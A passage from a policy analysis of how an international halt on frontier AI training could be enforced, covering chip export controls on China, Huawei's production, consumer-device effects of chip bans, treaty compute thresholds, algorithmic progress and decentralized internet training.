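Satellites can't detect this kind of cheating. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends that inspectors also monitor high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production, packaging and server assembly, which would force a cheater to hide the diversion at several plants.

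### The controls on China

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. A year later it restricted more types of equipment, extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, and clarified the limits on American support for advanced Chinese chip-making, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Netherlands also restricted some older lithography machines, and ASML has never sold an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to a customer in China. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

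American policy has since become less consistent. In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's plan for worldwide chip licensing. Since January 2026 officials have considered sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

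The controls are an imperfect test of a complete cut-off, because China had time to prepare and found ways around them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before the new limits took effect. It also says Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Researchers who took apart Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 found TSMC silicon and Korean memory inside.

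### What China can make now

Epoch AI's median estimates show how far Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, is behind Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

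Huawei's computing power in 2026 is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result. If Huawei's production is high, as the paper deliberately assumes, the share would fall from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

Memory currently limits Huawei more than processors do. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. The stockpile should run out this year. CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, could increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses.

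Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's software is also less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

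Huawei's chips also use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same computing power. The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* work out at about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, compared with about 0.8 for Colossus 2. A secret data centre with these older Ascend chips would therefore be easier for satellites to spot than an equivalent one with Nvidia chips.

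SMIC makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines. It uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is fourteen times longer, and prints the finest patterns in several exposures, a technique called multiple patterning. Each extra exposure takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the previous ones. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is now adopting. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of TSMC's 5-nanometre process from 2020 before the end of the decade.

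Huawei hopes to get around this limit by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It introduced the technique in a phone processor in 2026 but doesn't plan to use it in an AI chip until 2030. Stacking makes poor yields worse, because both layers have to work. At the 12% yield in Epoch AI's example, only about 1% of two-layer AI chips would work. But American controls don't cover most of the equipment for joining the layers, so China can pursue stacking more easily than EUV.

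### How close is a Chinese EUV machine?

The Chinese prototype was already producing EUV light by early 2025 but had made no working chips by that December. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic (TrendForce, 2025). *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. These forecasts may be compatible, since a prototype that prints a few chips is much less useful than a machine that can run all day in a factory. Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged in October that China still relies on DUV (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware*, 2026).

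Chinese DUV machines are closer to commercial use. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*). ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). The Chinese machines still need testing and perform far worse than ASML's, but they could keep some production going if foreign companies stopped servicing the machines they have already sold to China.

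### Do the controls delay China or help it catch up?

Epoch AI and the Council on Foreign Relations emphasise that export controls have delayed Huawei, leaving it with older manufacturing processes and too little memory while Nvidia keeps improving. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could buy from Chinese companies in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much AI compute as Nvidia.

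Critics think the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* argues that China will build what it can't buy. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Without the controls, much of that money might have gone to Nvidia. Chatham House adds that developers without enough chips have a strong reason to find more efficient methods.

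Both sides could be right, because the controls may keep China far behind during the 2020s and still leave it with an independent industry in the 2030s. Epoch AI calculates that if China could process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is close to the total AI compute that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

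Huawei's production in 2027 and 2028 should show which side has the stronger case, because the foreign stockpile will be gone by then. If output stays near Epoch AI's forecast for production using only Chinese memory, the bottleneck is still limiting production. Much higher output, or regular use of Chinese lithography machines at SMIC, would suggest that the bottleneck is weakening.

It will be hard to show that the export controls caused China's progress, since Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022. If critics of the controls are right that they did, Chinese companies should buy fewer Huawei chips whenever Washington relaxes the rules. Huawei's orders grew in 2026 even though the United States had begun to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which is some evidence against the critics. But demand for AI chips was so high that Huawei might have sold everything it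 made anyway.

### From controlling sales to controlling use

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, issued the November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The bureau says the rule is meant to keep companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

A seller needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold. The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

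Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

In four months, 760 H100s could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Data centres that share work over a network count together towards the limit, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster.

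The restrictions continue after the sale, so an owner who starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold may need a licence even if nobody planned this when the chips were exported. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies. Under the rule, chip designers without American approval will find it harder to have advanced chips made or packaged, which should help prevent another purchase like the one through Sophgo.

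The rule is a precedent for a halt because a government has set a compute threshold for chips in other countries and made it depend on how people use them. But officials check who the customer is rather than what the chips compute, so an American company can still rent 100,000 of them to train a frontier model. The rule also depends on what the seller knows, and it gives the United States no control over data centres full of Huawei chips.

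### What would change under a general halt

Under export controls, ASML, TSMC and the memory makers still serve customers elsewhere, and some of their products reach China through smugglers, shell companies and second-hand dealers. If these suppliers closed, China would lose those sources and the spare parts for its foreign machines. But thousands of experienced engineers would lose their jobs, and a state outside the agreement could recruit many of them. Former ASML staff have already helped China build a prototype lithography machine.

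Such a state would also no longer have to keep up with Nvidia. Huawei's 2026 output is small compared with Nvidia's, but 880,000 H100-equivalents could in principle complete a run of nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in four months, almost four times the highest proposed training cap. Even the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM could reach about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Huawei's weaker software would reduce these totals, but not enough to make them harmless. The controls may therefore keep China behind the United States without keeping it below a limit that matters for a halt.

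A halt would give countries outside it stronger reasons to build their own chip industry. They could no longer buy new AI chips, and anyone who made them would have little competition. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes letting countries that join its treaty keep buying monitored chips, to reduce this incentive. It is more cautious about selling chip-making equipment, even to members, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Any AI chips it had bought would last only a few years, but its factories would keep producing new ones. If China joined, the remaining countries would have to start from much further behind than China would.

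### How long would rebuilding take?

The answer depends on what survives:

| What a country would need to do | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Build a new fab with equipment from existing suppliers | 2 to 4 years, plus time to improve yields | Normal construction times |
| Turn an EUV prototype into a machine for commercial chips | 18 years at ASML's original pace | ASML's first prototype in 2001 and the first commercial chips in 2019 |
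| Reproduce the whole supply chain | More than a decade | If Anyone Builds It's estimate |

ASML's history makes the estimate of more than a decade plausible. At ASML's pace, China's prototype would lead to commercial chips around 2043. China can probably go faster, because its engineers know that EUV works and have old ASML parts to study. But ASML had specialist suppliers in several countries, and a state outside a halt would have to replace them all. If their staff and designs survived, ASML and Zeiss could rebuild their machines sooner than a newcomer could.

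But a country can make AI chips without EUV machines. SMIC already does so with DUV machines, many of which ASML sold to China legally. If governments dismantled only the EUV machines, China could keep making chips like the Ascend 950 without rebuilding anything. To be confident of a delay of a decade or more, governments would also have to remove or closely monitor the advanced DUV machines, which also make many kinds of ordinary chips.

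## Could phones, PCs and other consumer devices still be made and used?

ASML's machines print chips for phones and laptops as well as for AI, so the more of these machines governments remove, the fewer consumer devices companies can make. *If Anyone Builds It* nevertheless predicts that a halt would have "minimal impact on consumer hardware". Krueger wrote in April that consumers would lose little except AI if AI hardware went back a decade. Both claims are plausible for some ways of stopping AI chips but wrong for others.

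### What phones and AI chips share

TSMC makes most phone processors and nearly all AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68% of its $46.7 billion revenue and smartphones 21%, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Only part of the 68% comes from AI, because TSMC also counts PC processors as high-performance computing, according to 3DTested's *TSMC posts record quarter results*.

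Phones have contributed almost nothing to TSMC's recent growth. They brought in $9.8 billion in 2026, compared with about $9.9 billion a year earlier (30% of total revenue of $33.1 billion). Revenue from high-performance computing rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion over the same period.

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. In 2025, phone and AI chips mostly came from different generations. Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 chips used TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, while Apple and MediaTek used the 3-nanometre one, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

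That separation is disappearing as Nvidia moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which already provides 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 28% for the 5-nanometre process. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production, and phones and AI are both driving demand for its new 2-nanometre process, as 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*. A government that closed one of these fabs to stop AI chip production would increasingly stop phone chip production too.

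The three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also make ordinary memory for phones and PCs. PauseAI notes that these companies too use ASML's EUV machines.

### Which controls would spare consumers

The table lists the main options, starting with the most selective.

| What governments would stop | New AI chips | New phones and PCs |
|---|---|---|
| HBM and CoWoS packaging | Most current designs stop | Almost unaffected |
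| Listed chip designs | The listed designs stop, if inspectors can check the fabs | Unaffected, except for any gaming cards on the list |
| Fabs with EUV machines | The newest designs stop, but designs from 2020 remain possible | Processors go back to about 2019 |
| Spruce Pine quartz mines | Nearly all stop once stocks run out | Nearly all stop once stocks run out |

Phones and ordinary PCs don't use HBM. AI chips use about 90% of HBM and advanced packaging, so a ban on both would affect few other customers, mainly makers of scientific supercomputers and network equipment.

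Banning particular chip designs would also be selective, but inspectors would have to recognise them. *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty suggests looking for large amounts of HBM and for circuits built to multiply tables of numbers. HBM is the better sign, because recent phone processors and gaming cards also have such circuits. Size helps too, since an AI processor may have six times the area of a phone processor. But a designer could divide an AI chip into smaller pieces and join them during packaging, so inspectors would also need to check packaging plants.

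Closing the EUV fabs would set phones back by about seven years. TSMC made the processor for the 2019 iPhone 11 on a 7-nanometre process that doesn't need EUV. By TSMC's figures, its 5-nanometre process uses about 30% less power than the 7-nanometre one at the same speed, and 3 nanometres saves about a third more:

0.70 × 0.67 ≈ 0.47.

A phone processor on the old process would therefore use about twice as much power for the same work. Battery life would fall by less than half, because the screen and radio use power too. Supply would be a bigger problem. The 7-nanometre lines bring in only 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue, so phone makers would compete with PC and console makers for limited capacity.

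TSMC used the same older process to make Nvidia's A100, the AI chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. Closing the EUV fabs would do consumers serious harm and still leave the industry able to make enough chips for a training run of GPT-4's size.

Krueger's April plan also included the quartz mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, which he described as the source of most of the silicon in computer chips. The mines actually supply very pure quartz for crucibles. Manufacturers refine silicon from more ordinary quartz, melt it in a crucible at over 1,400°C and pull out a single crystal, which they slice into wafers. A less pure crucible would contaminate the silicon, and crucibles wear out quickly, so the industry needs a steady supply of very pure quartz.

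Closing the mines would stop most production of chips for cars, medical equipment and household appliances as well as for AI, and would hurt solar panel makers too. The effect would be slow. When Hurricane Helene closed the mines for a couple of weeks in 2024, chip factories kept running on existing stocks. This measure has the largest side effects of any in Krueger's plan, and a ban on HBM would do at least as much to stop AI, and do it sooner.

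### Would a halt make phones cheaper?

AI demand for memory already makes consumer devices more expensive. Phone shipments fell 22% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, according to the market research firm IDC in *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC blames memory costs and expects no recovery before 2028. Gibson (2026), in *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come*, calls the shortage "AI-led".

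In August, IDC forecast that the average phone price would rise 27.6% in 2026, to $581 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). In December, it forecast a further 16.5% rise in 2027, to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Together, these figures imply that the average phone will cost about 50% more in 2027 than in 2025. Shipments would fall to 953 million, the lowest since 2012 and about 300 million fewer than in 2025.

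Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines*, reports that memory prices are forcing manufacturers to cut mid-range and low-end phones. The loss of these cheaper models raises the average price, so the average overstates the increase for any one model. It also leaves fewer choices for people who can only afford a cheap phone.

Because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, the 80 gigabytes in one H100 take up wafers that could supply

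80 × 3 ÷ 12 = 20

phones with 12 gigabytes each, or about 27 phones at the higher ratio. AI servers also contain a lot of ordinary memory, so stopping new data centres would free more.

If governments banned HBM but left the memory factories open, the makers could use the same wafers for phone and PC memory. The extra supply would take months to reach shops, because a wafer spends months in production. But the makers would lose their most profitable product and might cut output to support prices, as they did after the market collapsed in 2023. Shutting down their EUV machines would instead make the memory shortage worse.

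Phone makers could also get more capacity on TSMC's newest production lines, at least at first. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, largely because it expects AI demand to last. Without AI customers, phone and PC companies would have to pay a larger share of the cost of each new manufacturing process, and TSMC would probably introduce new processes more slowly. Consumers might therefore get cheaper phones for a few years but smaller improvements later.

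### When does a consumer device count as an AI chip?

Any selective ban needs a legal definition that covers AI chips such as the H100 but not the chips in phones. High-end gaming cards are the hardest to classify, because they use the same basic design as AI chips.

American export rules limit individual chips by total processing performance, the measure also used in the November rule on rented chips. Since October 2023, a chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence for sale to China, even if the maker sells it for gaming. Below that score, the rules exempt chips that the maker does not design or market for data centres. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so Nvidia produced a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

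The January 2026 rule that eased sales of Nvidia's H200 to China added a higher threshold for deciding which chips can get a licence more easily (Mayer Brown, 2026). Chips qualify if they have a performance score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Compute Law Blog). Qualifying does not make a chip a consumer product.

MIRI's draft treaty counts all the chips in one place instead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no "bright line" separates AI chips from others. Their definition includes graphics processors and the neural processing units (NPUs) found in many phones, so they rely on the size of a cluster. A cluster needs monitoring if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). *If Anyone Builds It* says nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles.

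That is true of a few consoles, but the memory limit could apply to some surprising collections of devices. The figures below are calculated from the makers' published specifications, assuming that even memory shared with a device's main processor counts towards the limit.

| Device | Number that would exceed the speed limit | Number that would exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (80 GB) | 17 | 17 |
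| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 workstation card (96 GB) | 32 | 14 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card (24 GB) | 48 | 54 |
| Apple Mac Studio from 2025 (512 GB version) | About 280 | 3 |
| PlayStation 5 (16 GB) | About 770 | 81 |
| iPhone 16 (8 GB) | About 900 | 161 |

Three Mac Studios cost less than $30,000 in 2025, a small fraction of the price of 16 H100s. A gaming café with 48 top-end PCs would break the speed limit, because the draft treats chips in the same building as one cluster. The memory limit, read literally, would also cover a phone shop's stockroom. Another version of the definitions, *Article II* from *If Anyone Builds It*, has no memory limit, so it would exempt the Macs and the phone shop but not the café. If officials later halved the speed limit to 8 H100s, as Scher and colleagues consider possible, 24 gaming PCs would be enough to break it.

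The draft's rules for tracking new chips raise a similar problem. Inspectors must track each chip until it reaches a declared cluster, but a phone or gaming card never goes into one, and the definition of the chips to be tracked could include both. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to an annex, and elsewhere they ask governments to monitor only sales above one H100-equivalent. The same cut-off for tracking would exempt every consumer device in the table.

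Negotiators could combine the two approaches by counting only chips above the American score of 4,800 towards the cluster limit. This would exempt phones, consoles and Macs, but it would let a cheat link hundreds of chips that each scored 4,700. So the exemption would have to end when somebody connected the devices to train AI, which inspectors would have trouble noticing from outside. How much this matters depends on how well people can train models on consumer hardware.

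### What would still work if AI data centres went dark?

Phones, PCs and consoles that people already own would keep working. None of the main plans would confiscate them, and calls, cameras, documents and installed games don't need AI chips.

Most online services would continue too, because email, banking, file storage and ordinary websites run mainly on general-purpose servers. But Scher and colleagues note that AI chips often share a building with other chips, so inspectors would have to disconnect the AI equipment rather than cut the power to the whole site. Search engines, social networks and video sites would lose the AI systems that rank results and choose advertisements. They could go back to simpler methods, probably with worse results and less advertising income.

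AI features that run on the device itself would survive. Phones can recognise faces, improve photographs and transcribe speech without contacting a server, and many can run a small chatbot. To produce each token, the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory. With 4-bit weights, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 4 gigabytes, and a good phone can read about 60 gigabytes per second, so its top speed is

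60 ÷ 4 = 15 tokens per second.

That is faster than most people read, though the answers are much worse than a leading model's. Features that rely on a data centre for harder requests would lose that help.

Cloud chatbots such as ChatGPT, image and video generators, and AI coding assistants would stop. Their owners could serve only a few customers from ordinary servers, because a typical server reads its memory at about a fortieth of the combined speed of eight H100s. But all of these services could keep running on monitored chips under MIRI's draft, and a freeze on new buildings wouldn't switch any of them off.

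### Would consumers lose little except AI?

Krueger's claim is largely right if governments stop only HBM, advanced packaging and AI chip designs. New phones and PCs would remain available, probably with cheaper memory. People would lose cloud AI if governments also switched off the existing chips, and enthusiasts might lose the best gaming cards.

The claim is wrong if governments close the fabs that make the newest chips. Krueger says phones and laptops have barely improved in a decade, and an old phone is often good enough for messages, web pages and video. But going back a decade would mean using 16-nanometre processors, which by TSMC's figures use five or six times as much power as 3-nanometre ones for the same work. Thin laptops would lose much of their battery life, games would look worse, and ordinary cloud services would need more electricity. The losses would grow gradually as people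 replaced their current devices.

Keeping chip factories open wouldn't guarantee better phone chips. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* would restrict research on manufacturing "AI-relevant chips", and the newest manufacturing processes are used for both phone and AI chips. TSMC plans to start mass production of its next major process, A14, in 2028. A strict reading of the article could prevent that, and phones would then improve mainly through better software, cameras and batteries.

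## How long would a compute limit hold as training gets cheaper?

Exempting phones, consoles and gaming PCs from a halt is safe only while they are far too weak to train a dangerous model. They get closer to being able to every year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. This algorithmic progress is the main technical threat to any halt. It weakens every limit on chips or training, even if nobody cheats.

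OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The improvement comes from better model designs, training procedures and data. The term "algorithmic progress" usually covers all three.

### How fast is the requirement falling?

Researchers measure the fall in required compute in two ways. They can choose a level of ability, such as a score on a set of tests, and find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line fitted through those models shows how quickly the requirement fell. They can also fit a statistical model that relates compute, ability and release date across many AI models.

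In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects estimates from both methods, including those from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Estimate | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
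| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, depending on how it averages the results | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

Ho's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range of 2 to 6, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to 3 or 4, including a guess by Amodei.

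The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. The 2024 study covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages, in which developers teach a model to reason step by step. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute.

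There are also few data points, so one unusual pair of models can distort the trend. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that counted as a month of progress, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

Some of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute and leave out what was used to train the large one, so the saving looks like a better training method.

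This matters for a halt because MIRI's figure describes catch-up progress, the falling cost of an ability that some model already has. That rate applies if today's best models are already dangerous. If the dangerous models have not been built yet, a secret developer would have no such model to copy, and the highest estimates would probably overstate how fast the cost would fall.

### What this does to a limit on chips

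Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. At a factor of 3 a year, the number falls to 10,000 after

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

At a factor of 60, it takes about seven months. The table continues the calculation, assuming that the training run always lasts equally long.

| Chips needed | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 10 a year | Factor of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
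| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 | 8 years | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 chips, so governments could no longer rely on them after seven months to two years. Once training needed only 16 chips, the model could be trained on a cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Nobody knows whether training methods could improve enough for one chip to suffice, but Barnett thinks controlling compute would no longer work at that point.

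Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly gain in computation per dollar at a factor of about 1.3, which would raise a factor of 3 to nearly 4 for a buyer with a fixed budget. Closing the chip factories would stop the gain from better chips but not the factor of 3.

### Would progress continue without large experiments?

The table assumes that methods would improve as quickly during a halt as they do now, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested past improvements on small models and found that the most important ones save more compute in larger training runs. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

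Extrapolating these results to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Training runs were growing about fourfold a year over the same period, so the apparently steady progress may come largely from a few old discoveries that give larger gains at larger scale. That part of the progress would end if training runs stopped growing.

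The largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion extrapolates to a scale 100,000 times larger. Ho also points out that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data may explain this. Developers could keep improving their data during a halt if they had enough chips to test it.

Many useful experiments are small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis which found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The most valuable methods may need more compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Engineers at the leading companies also report that many ideas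 work in small experiments and then fail in large ones.

A ban on large runs would therefore probably slow the improvement of methods without stopping it. Nobody has measured how large the slowdown would be. Thousands of copies of an AI system could make up some of the loss by working on small experiments at once. An Epoch AI report listed in the organisation's *AI software progress* argues that even millions of copies might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work and recombining the results.

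### Could home computers replace a data centre?

Gaming PCs far outnumber AI data centres, and no proposed treaty would collect the PCs. But training a large model on them would require linking them over the internet.

The simplest method gives every machine a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After each step, the machines exchange their corrections to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights and 16-bit numbers, the corrections take up 200 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need

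200 × 8,000 ÷ 20 = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours, for one exchange. A full training run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years, even at a more typical 60 megabits per second.

Low-communication training avoids most of this delay:

1. The machines exchange corrections less often. With DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each machine can train alone for up to 500 steps before an exchange, with only a small loss of quality.
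2. Each machine sends only its largest corrections, as low-precision numbers. It saves the rest and adds them to later exchanges.
3. The machines keep computing while the data travel.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used the first two techniques to train the largest model that anyone has completed over the internet. Every 30 steps, each participant sent only one correction in 64, using 14 bits for its value and position. Such an upload would take 18 minutes instead of 22 hours for the 100-billion-weight model above. The participants had faster connections than most homes and spent an average of 70 seconds on communication for every 20 minutes of computing.

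The table compares this run with three others. The compute figures assume six operations per weight for each token of training data.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Hardware | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | About 20 groups of eight B200s | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
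| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards | 3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Orion-100B (2026, unfinished) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 A100s | 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Its training took about a thousandth of the compute that 100,000 H100s could supply in 90 days, and half of what MIRI's draft would allow with approval. Each participant ran eight B200s rather than a home computer. Eight B200s are equal to about 18 H100s, so every participant would have exceeded the draft's limit on unmonitored chips.

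### The limits of memory and coordination

Covenant's participants needed such powerful machines because each had to hold the whole model. Cruz notes in *Orion-100B* that this method can't train a model too large for the smallest participant's memory. The alternative is to divide the model's layers among the machines. Each machine then needs much less memory but must pass its intermediate results to the next one for every batch of data.

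Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained Pluralis-8B this way. They split the model into seven stages, compressed the traffic between them about a hundredfold, and routed work around computers that were slow or had dropped out. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. For the same nominal computing power, the network achieved 63% of the output of H100s in a data centre.

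At the same rate per contributor, a network of about 1,400 people could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft bans training, in a year. Matching 100,000 H100s over 90 days would take nearly 3 million people. These figures are rough and probably too low, because efficiency tends to fall as a network grows. Epoch AI estimates that training across 10,000 machines with DiLoCo might need six times as much computation as training in one place.

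Larger models are even harder to train. The Orion-100B team divided its model among single A100s in five data centres, with typical upload speeds above 850 megabits per second, and reached about 65% of normal data-centre speed. It stopped after two days because of the cost. At its rate of 9,000 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years. The run used no consumer machines, which Cruz plans to add later, so it doesn't yet show that home computers could train a model of this size.

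The compute used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI doubts that internet training projects will catch up this decade, because somebody has to gather the machines. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly enough for a GPT-4-sized run, which is far above MIRI's limit but well below today's frontier.

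A public network would also be easy to notice during a halt, since it has to recruit strangers. Distributed training would be more useful to a state with several hidden clusters, because the state would need no volunteers and could lay its own fast cables. Google DeepMind (2026) has tested a way to train one model across separate groups of chips, with training continuing even when an entire group fails. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but thinks a skilled opponent might disguise the traffic.

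Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered machines than pre-training, because machines can generate attempts at tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. People can therefore use scattered hardware to improve a published model long before they can train a comparable one from scratch.

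### Models that are already public

A halt on training can't take back models whose weights people have already downloaded. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. The leading open model in that comparison, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

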